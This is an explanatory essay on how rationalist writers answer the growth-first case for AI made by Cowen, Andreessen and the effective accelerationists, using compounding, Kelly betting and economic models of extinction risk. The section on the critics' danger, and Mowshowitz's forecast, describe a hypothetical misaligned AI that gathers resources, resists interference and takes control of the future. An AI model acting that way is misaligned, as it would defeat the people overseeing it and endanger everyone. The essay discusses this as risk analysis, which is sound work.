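# Rationalist replies to the growth-first case for AI: Scott Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz and Eliezer Yudkowsky

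## What is the growth-first case for AI, and how much of it do its rationalist critics accept?

The growth-first view is that policy, including policy on artificial intelligence (AI), should aim above all to raise long-run economic growth. Its best-known defenders are the economist Tyler Cowen, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the effective accelerationists, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022 and whose members want people to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. They disagree about a good deal, but all of them think delay does serious harm because people lose wealth, cures and discoveries.

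Some of the sharpest replies have come from the rationalists, the community of writers and readers around LessWrong, a forum Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Yudkowsky and the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz argue that "grow as fast as possible" is a bad rule for a technology that could end humanity. They agree with the growth advocates they are criticising on most other questions of economic policy, so the argument is mainly about whether AI is an exception.

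### Why one percentage point matters so much

Cowen gave the view its most careful philosophical defence in his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). In *The Case for the Longer Term*, a summary of the book, he says that commitments to sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights should govern social philosophy. His case for growth starts from an old problem, which is that most policies help some people and hurt others, and philosophers have no agreed method for weighing the gains against the losses. Cowen thinks the weighing is easy when the difference in wealth is large. Nearly everyone is better off in Denmark today than they would have been in the Denmark of 1930. If a much richer society is better for nearly everyone in it, then we can endorse the choices that lead to one, which are those that raise the growth rate and keep it up.

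This argument depends mostly on compounding. An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its original size after *t* years. After 100 years, income is about 7 times its starting level at 2% growth and about 19 times at 3%. One extra percentage point, which few voters would notice in any given year, makes people more than two and a half times as rich after a century and about seven times as rich after two. Cowen's example is that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had the living standards of Mexico.

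If one policy makes everyone 10% richer once without changing the growth rate, and another adds 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, the second will leave people richer after about a century. This is why Cowen opposes redistribution that slows growth but supports redistribution that speeds it up, such as programmes against malnutrition.

A gain that arrives in 100 years matters this much to people today only if the well-being of those who receive it is not heavily discounted. Someone who discounts future well-being at 3% a year values a benefit a century away at about a nineteenth of the same benefit now, which almost exactly cancels the effect of 3% growth. Cowen therefore also has to assume that well-being doesn't matter less just because it comes later. He credits the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued for a social discount rate of zero, and presents the book as an attempt to work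 out the consequences. He adds that the rate need not be exactly zero in every case, as long as the chance of a far better future carries decisive weight in present choices.

Cowen qualifies the growth-first position in two ways. He uses "wealth" to mean gross domestic product adjusted for leisure, the state of the environment and other things. He also thinks economists have a fair idea of which policies damage growth but a much poorer idea of which ones raise it.

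### Does "sustainable" growth include survival?

Cowen places two limits on the pursuit of growth, and both could bear on AI. The first is rights, which he treats as absolute. But he calls them a kind of placeholder in the argument and does not specify what they cover, so it is hard to tell whether exposing everybody to a small chance of death would violate them.

The second limit, sustainability, gives the critics' case more support. Cowen often uses the word with the environment in mind, but he also describes the whole book as a case for paying attention to the "stability and sustainability of civilization". The philosopher Agnes Callard, replying to Cowen in the same exchange, lists guarding against nuclear war among his recommendations. When he asks himself where the book is weakest, he picks the fear that progress tends to reverse, making its gains temporary. It would be very odd to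 care about all this and be indifferent to extinction, which would end growth permanently.

Suppose that society can grow at 3% a year with a 1% yearly chance of extinction, or at 2% with no such chance. After a century on the fast path, the chance that anyone is alive is about 37%. Survivors would be 19 times richer, but if extinction counts as zero, the expected multiple is only about 7.0. The slow path guarantees 7.2, so the extinction risk slightly outweighs the extra point of growth. Someone who wants to maximise *sustainable* growth, and who does not discount the future, should therefore sometimes choose the slower path.

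I take it, then, that Cowen's principle already has room for the exception that the rationalists want.

The critics share his premise about future people. If later generations count fully, an event that prevents all of them from existing is about the worst thing that could happen. He disagrees with the critics about a later step in the argument. In 2023 he argued that AI's long-run effects are too uncertain for fears of extinction to justify holding it back.

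### From growth in general to AI in particular

AI is at most a side issue in Cowen's book, but Andreessen makes it the centre of the case. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and published two long essays on the subject in 2023.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argues that smarter people do better in almost every part of life, and that human intelligence produced the science, medicine and technology that lifted us out of subsistence farming. He says AI lets people add to that intelligence. Every child could have an endlessly patient tutor, and every scientist a capable collaborator. Productivity would then rise and prices would fall, leaving people with money to spend on other things, and that new demand would create new industries and jobs. If machines replaced all existing human labour, he expects that productivity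 would grow at an unprecedented rate and that entrepreneurs would hire both people and AI to meet the new demand.

He considers five risks and takes one seriously as a danger of AI itself, which is that bad people will use it to do bad things. His remedy is to enforce existing laws and to build AI for defence. He calls the idea that AI might decide to kill everyone a "category error" because, he says, AI is code that people own and control and has no goals of its own. The greatest risk, in his view, is that China gains global dominance in AI. He concludes that companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, and that governments should put no regulatory barriers in the way of open-source AI.

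Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) declared in grander terms that "everything good is downstream of growth". He writes that growth has three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he argues that only technology can be a lasting source. He thinks AI matters most because intelligence produces technology, and he wants intelligence and energy to increase each other indefinitely.

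The manifesto also makes the moral claim that gives the growth-first case for AI much of its force. Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls such preventable deaths a form of murder. The argument is strong even without the word "murder". Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent one death in a hundred, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. Critics have to reply that AI risks a greater harm. The manifesto does little to help readers assess that reply, since it mentions "existential risk" only in a list of names for a campaign of demoralisation against technology. "Sustainability", the word on which Cowen's principle depends, also appears only in that list.

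Two of the manifesto's "patron saints" are the pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc). One of them, Beff Jezos (the physicist Guillaume Verdon), introduced the movement in a May 2022 tweet, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) gave the movement a theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start with a hypothesis from physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use up more of the energy around it. Life is one such arrangement, and intelligence helps life find more energy. They see capitalism as a further form of intelligence, which steers resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. The aim of e/acc is to speed up this process.

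Two practical commitments follow in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The first is a strong preference for markets over central control. The founders argue that regulators work with simple models of a chaotic system and suppress the variety on which adaptation depends. The second is that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. Its founders expect that intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. They do not worry that unconscious machines will inherit the universe, because they think evolution would favour conscious ones.

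Cowen, by contrast, values growth for what it does for people, and Andreessen insists that the machines work for us. AI replacing humanity would therefore be a catastrophe by both men's standards, but not necessarily by those of e/acc.

In 2026 the growth-first camp has considerable influence in Washington. Andreessen sits on President Trump's science council. Its co-chair, the investor David Sacks, helped to build what Basu calls an "accelerationist AI doctrine" (*The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, 2026). The White House's September accord with AI companies relies on voluntary safeguards instead of new federal mandates (Basu, *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, 2026). AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That total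 includes money from Anthropic, so not all of it came from the growth-first camp.

### The critics and the danger they have in mind

Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, the successor to *Slate Star Codex*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional player of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, writes long, frequent commentary on AI at *Don't Worry About the Vase*. Yudkowsky has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s and co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He is the most pessimistic of the three, and the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarizes their view of superintelligence.

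Their argument uses the term "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would be horrific, but it would not count because the loss would not be permanent. The survivors could rebuild, and on Cowen's arithmetic a few centuries of growth would make their descendants far richer than we are.

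The rationalists use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. This usage is older and narrower than the US government's. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that a September order made "Super Intelligence" the preferred federal term for AI in general.

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse. It need not have feelings or be alive to do this. A chess program pursues checkmate in the sense that its moves reliably tend towards it, and it will take your queen if that helps. The worry comes from how developers build modern AI. They adjust a very large number of internal values until the system's outputs score well in training, rather than writing its aims in by hand. Good scores are compatible with many different aims, some of which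 would lead to very different behaviour outside training.

The critics fear a capable AI system with the wrong goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so such a system has reason to gather resources and resist interference. People can notice and fix the problem in a weak system, but they may not get a second attempt with a superintelligence. Andreessen rejects this argument at the first step because he denies that AI has goals at all. Cowen instead doubts that anyone can foresee the outcome.

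### Where the critics want faster growth

The critics who hold such views do not distrust technology in general, as their writing on medicine shows most clearly. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about why institutions fail, Yudkowsky discusses intravenously fed infants who suffered for years because American hospitals could not readily give them a better formula, based on fish oil. Alexander tells the same story in a 2021 essay on the Food and Drug Administration, the agency that approves medicines in the United States, and argues that its caution routinely causes deaths. Both writers made Andreessen's point about deaths caused by delay before his manifesto appeared.

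Alexander regards the political defeat of nuclear power as a serious mistake. He also favours building more homes, although he has questioned the common claim that making cities denser makes them cheaper. Mowshowitz founded Balsa Research, a small non-profit that campaigns against the Jones Act, a 1920 law that restricts shipping between American ports to vessels built and largely crewed by Americans. Balsa has also taken up housing and environmental permits. Someone lukewarm about growth would be unlikely to choose such unglamorous causes.

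*Inadequate Equilibria* opens with Yudkowsky's complaint that the Bank of Japan kept money too tight for years, losing the country an enormous amount of output. He has also long hoped that biotechnology will lengthen human life and raise human intelligence. But he has a reservation about economic growth in general, which separates him from Cowen more than an exception for AI alone would. In a 2013 post, he asked whether slower economic growth might improve the chances of building AI safely by allowing more time.

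## Why does Scott Alexander say that even a good bet does not justify staking everything?

Alexander made his main argument for the AI exception in *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, a March 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten. He was replying to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI working on the safety of its products. Aaronson is more excited by what AI could teach people than by economic growth but, like growth advocates, he argues that people who fought frightening technologies in the past did great harm.

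### Aaronson's case for going ahead

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson recalls the activists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, certain that they were protecting the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and nuclear weapons. He says they burdened the industry with bureaucracy and drove up its costs, so countries burned more fossil fuel, which worsened climate change. Campaigners who want to shut down AI may be just as certain and also wrong.

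Aaronson also defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says his own "might be as high as 0.02". Some readers took this for a forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), he explained that it was a risk he might accept, although he also put the chance that the AI race will play a central part in human extinction at around 2%. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured continuing with "extreme caution". With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, without counting future generations.

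### Alexander's two replies

Alexander agrees that opposition to nuclear power did harm and thinks that housing reviews did similar harm. His first reply is that a general pattern does not settle a special case. If Osama bin Laden set up a laboratory to breed super-viruses, nobody would have to leave him alone just because past fears of technology were exaggerated.

Bin Laden's laboratory is an easy case, though, because everyone knows what he would do with it. One reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that opponents of nuclear power probably thought it was about as dangerous as Alexander thinks AI is, so they could have claimed a special case too. Alexander's reply works only if there is separate evidence that AI is a special case.

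In his second reply, Alexander agrees that technology is a great bet, and that a world which invents fuels, refrigerants and medicines, and sometimes causes harm with them, is far better than one which never tries. But he argues that a sensible gambler never stakes everything on a single bet, however good, and he thinks that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world amounts to staking everything.

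### The casino example

Alexander uses the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing what share of one's wealth to stake on a repeated favourable bet so that wealth grows fastest in the long run. In his example, a gambler starts with $1,000 at a casino that offers even-money bets, which the gambler wins 75% of the time.

Staking $1 a round is safe but earns little. The average gain is 50 cents a round, so after five rounds the gambler has $1,002.50 on average (Alexander's figure of $1,008 is a slip). Staking everything multiplies wealth by 1.5 a round on average, to about $7,594 after five. But the gambler has to win all five rounds to keep any of it. That leaves a 24% chance (0.75^5) of ending with $32,000 and a 76% chance of losing everything.

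Kelly's rule gives a stake in between. Suppose the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of current wealth each time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. In a long run of bets about three quarters are wins, so wealth grows each round by a typical factor of

(1 + *f*)^0.75 × (1 − *f*)^0.25.

For even-money bets, this factor is largest when *f* equals the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The gambler should therefore stake half, and wealth then grows by about 14% a round in the long run. Staking more is worse, and at 90% wealth shrinks by about 9% a round, even though each bet is still favourable.

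| Stake each round | Average after five rounds | Most likely result | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,002.50 | $1,003 | 0 |
| Half of current wealth | $3,052 | $2,531 | 0 |
| Everything | $7,594 | $0 | 76% |

Alexander ends by applying this to civilisation. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with a 50-50 chance of going badly, there will be some deadly accidents and a great deal of prosperity. If they try ten technologies like AI at the same odds, humanity has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten and becoming unimaginably rich. Otherwise, it dies out.

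### Does the Kelly rule support the conclusion?

Several readers objected that Alexander had misapplied the Kelly rule. He assumes for the sake of argument that every extra dollar is worth as much to the gambler as the last. Such a gambler should stake everything each round, because that produces the highest average, which is all that matters to them. Kelly betting maximises expected utility only if utility is the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling is worth the same as the one before.

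The Kelly rule does have a merit that doesn't depend on any view about utility. As another reader noted, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who keeps staking any other share, given enough rounds. But this only describes what nearly always happens, so it need not persuade someone who cares about the average outcome. Suppose each of Alexander's ten gambles would triple the value of civilisation if it succeeded. The average outcome is then about 58 times today's value, all of it from the one case in 1,024 where humanity survives and is 59,049 times better off. Kelly's mathematics can't show that taking these gambles would be wrong.

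Switching to logarithmic utility causes the opposite problem. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything would outweigh any finite benefit. Alexander doesn't accept that conclusion. He allows that even the first vaccination carried some minuscule chance of creating a germ that killed everyone, and he would find a future in which nobody ever built AI depressing. He needs to count extinction as a very large but finite loss, which the Kelly rule does not do.

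Other readers questioned whether AI is a single bet. People developed the chess program Stockfish, the image generator Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT separately, and could see how each turned out. On this view, Kelly's advice is to keep going, raising the stakes after successes and lowering them after failures. That is good advice as long as people survive the failures and can learn from them. But successes with weaker systems may provide little evidence about a superintelligence.

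One reader objected that refusing to build AI is the all-in bet, since AI can be developed to varying degrees while abstaining is absolute. A permanent ban would indeed stake everything on the world getting by without AI, which might be a bad gamble if AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. But a delay is different because people can resume the project later, which they could not do after an extinction.

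Alexander's argument depends most on the 50-50 odds, which he assumes. At Aaronson's 2% risk, humanity would survive ten such gambles 82% of the time. At one in a million, AI would hardly be worth discussing alongside nuclear war. Not knowing the odds does not justify going ahead, and Alexander calls the inference that it does the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. But the casino example does not establish what the odds are. It also leaves out rivals. A gambler can avoid the risk by walking away, but a country that stops developing AI may still face it if another country continues.

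### Putting a finite price on extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to work out how much extinction risk is reasonable to accept for faster growth. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. Society chooses how long to run it. He sets the utility of being dead at zero and the value of a year of life, for an average American today, at six times a year's consumption. Extinction is then a finite loss even under logarithmic utility, because death has its own fixed utility and is no longer treated as consumption falling towards zero.

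One more year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing lives worth six times consumption. The expected loss is 6% of consumption, which is less than the gain, so society should continue. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and society should stop when the ratio reaches ten, because the expected loss then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable to people.

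Under logarithmic utility, the best stopping point comes after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is about one in three. Jones then tries utility functions in which extra wealth loses its value faster, as measured by γ (gamma), which is 1 for logarithmic utility. At γ = 2, the best stopping point comes after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% risk of extinction. At γ = 3, the risk is 2%. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, all three values of γ imply that society should never switch the AI on.

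With γ = 2 and today's consumption set at 1, the utility of consuming *c* is 7 − 1/*c*. Life today scores 6, and no amount of wealth can raise the score above 7, so even infinite wealth is worth only a sixth more than an ordinary American life. Alexander's argument lacked this limit on the value of the prize. With the limit, even a gambler who cares only about the average outcome will refuse to risk everything.

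In his second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a single risk when AI is adopted, and asks how large that risk could be before society should refuse to adopt it. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and people live to 100 on average.

| What a successful AI delivers | Highest acceptable risk, near-logarithmic utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
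| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, lifespans doubled | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, lifespans doubled | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With exactly logarithmic utility (γ = 1), infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain annihilation, a result Jones calls unappealing. He notes that much of economics favours values of γ above 1. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that the answer depends heavily on whether γ is above or below 1. They warn that such models use γ to describe both how individuals trade consumption now against consumption later and how much extinction risk humanity should bear. Someone could be relaxed about the timing of consumption and still be very cautious about extinction.

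The lower half of the table is awkward for Alexander's argument. In these models, extra years of life do not lose their value as extra wealth does, so an AI that doubles lifespans can justify a risk of more than one in four. A lower discount rate gives more weight to the future. As the rate approaches zero, the acceptable risk also falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, which is a problem for anyone who shares Cowen's near-zero discounting and wants to race ahead. But the acceptable risk rises above 90% if AI also doubles lifespans, because all later generations enjoy the longer lives.

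That last figure depends on two questionable assumptions. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he acknowledges that many people disagree. He also assumes that the choice is now or never. If society could wait, make the AI safer and then have the longer lives anyway, taking the risk today would only bring those lives sooner. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow for pauses, and a correction to the code in August 2025 showed that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

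Society can also pay to improve the odds. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what safety is worth, giving no weight to future generations. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. In his baseline, the risk of extinction is 1% and arrives after ten years. Half of that risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part.

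The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best spending level to 29.5%. Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran ten million simulations with different values, and the best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them it was zero, because the danger was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Even so, a selfish society with Aaronson's estimate of the risk would have reason to spend huge sums on safety.

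### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make existential risk an academic subject, so his latest work surprised many of his admirers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette. Everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. Unlike Alexander's gambler, who can keep the $1,000 by leaving the casino, Bostrom's patient will die if they do nothing.

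He counts only the interests of people who already exist. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Launching it raises their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, so the break-even risk is 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the break-even risk would be 33%.

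Bostrom sees the problem with assuming that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as good. Few people, he says, would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. He therefore counts extra years for progressively less, using a gentle rate of decline from health economics. In the simple comparison above, this lowers the break-even risk only to about 93%.

Breaking even is a low bar, and Bostrom uses his other models to work out when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die in the meantime. By his basic formula, if the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system, so in many of his later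 models the best plan is to build it quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

Bostrom's argument serves Alexander's opponents better than the nuclear analogy, because Bostrom admits the danger and still favours speed. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), finds the argument reckless. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and reduces people's interests to the length and quality of their own lives, when most people also care about what happens after they die. He says an average person would not accept a 95% risk of an AI apocalypse, or even a 1% risk, for a chance of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence. Bostrom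 does not discuss consent, although his account implies that the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable.

Bostrom concedes much of this. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he says he would not endorse the focus on existing people all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view. In 2003 he argued that if all possible future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk. Cowen also counts future people, so a defender of his growth principle can't simply borrow the surgery argument, in which the patient is only the present generation.

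## How do Alexander and Mowshowitz answer Cowen, Andreessen and the effective accelerationists?

Cowen made his case for going ahead with AI in March 2023, on his blog *Marginal Revolution*. He says no one at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era had much idea what would follow, and no one can do better with AI. He worries when people argue themselves into fearing extinction. Because destroying is easier than creating, he argues, anyone who imagines the future from scratch will find disasters easy to describe but struggle to see how everything might hold together. He calls extinction a "distant possibility", but says the same of every other future anyone might imagine. He concludes that society should "take the plunge".

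### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Alexander replied to Cowen within days, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to reason that because nobody can predict what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, being unable to predict what it would do would not reassure anyone.

Alexander then looks for a version of Cowen's argument that works, and suggests that Cowen may be relying on base rates. People have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, so the rate is close to zero. Alexander counters that about a dozen times, a species on the human family tree has produced a more intelligent successor, which then wiped it out, so the rate is close to 100%. His list is not very good, since *Homo habilis* did not build *Homo erectus*, and a species that evolves into another has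 not been killed by it. The list of inventions also has problems, since none of them was smarter than its inventors, and nobody would be left to record one that killed everyone. Alexander only needs to show that neither list is obviously the right one.

Cowen may instead mean that extinction has a 1% chance because it is one of a hundred possible futures. Alexander points out that the aliens on the ship might want to buy uranium, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. Listing more harmless motives does not make the ship safer, because the possibilities need not be equally likely.

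A third reading is that we should assume there is no danger until someone proves there is one. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, but nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, though he does not derive the figure. He wants Cowen to give a number too, because Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%. He says that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50% chance. This rule is weaker than the rest of his post. Aliens, for example, might kill us, trade with us or ignore us, and those three outcomes can't each have a 50% chance. But his main point holds, because ignorance doesn't justify a number near zero either.

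### What Mowshowitz adds

Mowshowitz answered Cowen's post line by line. He agrees with Cowen about almost every past technology, and even about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He disagrees about AI that is more capable than people, and makes his own forecast about it.

Mowshowitz argues that an AI smarter and faster than people, and able to copy itself, will be far more powerful than they are. Somebody will give it an ambitious goal. In 2023 programmers were already building tools to turn GPT into an agent, a program that takes actions by itself. Taking control of the future is a good way to achieve almost any ambitious goal, so a capable enough system will do that. Mowshowitz thinks many of the details could change without changing the result. When people first mastered fire, he says, an observer could have predicted that they would come to dominate the Earth without foreseeing anything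 else in history.

He also claims that true agnosticism should make us pessimistic, because most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing we value. This repeats the mistake Alexander warns against, of counting possibilities as if they were equally likely. Developers train systems, test them and try to keep the ones that behave well, so they are not picking a mind at random. The critics doubt that this will work on a superintelligence, but they need evidence about training to show that it won't.

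Cowen also argues that if America holds back, China will build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz allows that this could be decisive. If the chance that everyone dies were 50% with America building it and 75% with China building it (he does not endorse these numbers), America might have to go ahead, but with a heavy heart. Even then, the rivalry would be no reason to think the risk is small.

### A better version of Cowen's argument

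Cowen's remark about destruction being easier than creation deserves more attention than Alexander gives it. Societies usually recover from shocks through millions of small adjustments that nobody could list in advance, so persuasive stories of doom will circulate whether or not the danger is real. Suppose you put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and you think a persuasive argument for it would turn up 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not. Hearing one should raise your estimate only to 11%.

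This is a good reason not to be swayed by a decade of LessWrong posts. But it leaves your estimate roughly where it started, at 10%, and Cowen has not given his own starting estimate.

He could also apply the uncertainty to policy. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can foresee the effects of slowing it down either, so perhaps we should fall back on growth, the rule with the best record. That is a fair objection to elaborate plans, but the record comes from technologies that left people in charge. Surprises can also be dangerous. After a run of advances in cryptography, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities nobody had considered, some with terrifying consequences.

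More recently, Cowen has pointed to markets, arguing in *why i think ai take off is relatively slow* that traders know about AI, but current prices do not imply a very rapid transformation. According to Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, by September 2026 Cowen was challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias replies that most of the investment advice he has had from such people was optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to become enormously powerful, and a bet on extinction can never pay out. Share prices can therefore indicate how powerful investors expect AI to be, but provide very little evidence about whether it will kill us.

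### Half a percentage point a year

Cowen expects AI to raise economic growth by about half a percentage point a year, which he calls "very much a guess". After 30 years, that would make people about 16% richer than they would otherwise be. He says the forecast does not come from pessimism about what AI can do. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in January 2025, he said lightly regulated industries would adopt AI quickly while others might take 30 years. He argued that as intelligence becomes abundant, whatever remains scarce will hold the economy back.

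Patel objected that AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many workers. Mowshowitz took Patel's side and accused Cowen of a "Lump of Intelligence fallacy". He was adapting the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Andreessen uses that fallacy against people who fear for their jobs. Mowshowitz argued that cheap intelligence would have new uses, including finding ways around the bottlenecks. He could make sense of the interview only by assuming that AI progress stalls and nobody builds a superintelligence. Even then, he thought Cowen's assumptions implied faster growth than Cowen expects.

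Cowen may be right that AI will be adopted slowly, as electricity was, but that weakens the case for hurrying. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth, a one-year delay leaves people only about 0.5% poorer than they would have been. Slow adoption also provides little protection if the systems are very capable, as Cowen expects, because an AI could break into a power grid even if much of the economy had yet to adopt the technology.

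### The Dial of Progress

By June 2023 Mowshowitz had begun to wonder whether Cowen and Andreessen meant their arguments literally. Cowen had just responded to a public statement, signed by many leading AI researchers, that AI poses a risk of extinction, and Andreessen had published the first of his two essays. Mowshowitz admired both men but found their arguments bizarrely poor, so he proposed an explanation he called the Dial of Progress.

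On this theory, they believe public debate can't handle fine distinctions, and that society in effect has a single dial for how freely people can build houses, power stations and AI. Any warning about AI, however narrow, turns the dial down for everything. The resulting rules would protect established companies and block useful products without preventing extinction. Someone who believes this will cheer for progress in public, whatever the merits of a particular argument, and leave safety to quiet private efforts, some of which Cowen has supported.

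Mowshowitz thinks the theory is partly true, because during the Covid pandemic most people simply wanted more restrictions or fewer. If society really had only one dial, he writes, "I would crank that sucker as high as it can go", even though AI might then kill everyone. He thinks a richer and more hopeful society would make better decisions about AI. He also thinks growth advocates would be more willing to accept caution on AI if they were not losing on every other issue.

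He admits this even though he regards catastrophe as the default result of building superintelligence. So his case for restraint depends on society being able to treat AI differently from other technologies. History suggests that it can. From the 1970s, American regulators made nuclear power stations very hard to build while leaving software almost alone. Mowshowitz notes that even during Covid, people who insisted on the details won more sensible rules about masks and outdoor gatherings.

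He offered the growth advocates several trades:

- Both sides would discuss honestly how far the single-dial theory is true.
- People worried about AI would concentrate on persuading officials and AI companies instead of the general public, and growth advocates would support them privately.
- Instead of a slowdown, the worriers would ask for as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable, an idea he credits to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.
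- The worriers would campaign harder for housing, energy and immigration. Growth advocates would do the same, and would decline to discuss extinction instead of making bad arguments about it.

Nobody could have enforced these deals. One LessWrong reader warned that a mass movement against AI might form whether the rationalists wanted it or not, and by September 2026 Smith (2026) wrote in *Roundup #88* that Americans were getting scared. Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that Andreessen's firm helped to fund Leading the Future, a $100 million group that aims to defeat candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. The firm also pushed successfully for an executive order against state AI laws, according to Johnston (2026) in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a critical account from a campaign group.

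The theory is also weak because it explains why people hold a view instead of showing that the view is wrong. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about his opponents. In Cowen's case he has a defence, because he had answered Cowen's arguments three months earlier. But Cowen may mean what he says, since he was sceptical about long-range prediction in *Stubborn Attachments*, years before this dispute.

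The theory fits Andreessen less well. Another reader pointed out that he has opposed new housing near his own home, which is odd for someone who wants more progress everywhere. The same reader suggested a simpler motive, that his public enthusiasm attracts start-ups and investors to his firm.

### Toasters and cults

Andreessen says that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it won't come to life any more than a toaster will. But a chess program is not alive either, and it still picks moves that help it win. If Mowshowitz is right that people will give AI goals, it doesn't matter whether AI has desires of its own.

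Andreessen also promises that AI tutors will be infinitely compassionate. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, objects that Andreessen treats AI as virtuous in one place and as mere code in another. If Andreessen only means that the tutors will behave compassionately, then AI can have goals in the same sense, by behaving as if it had them. Unlike the rationalists, Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

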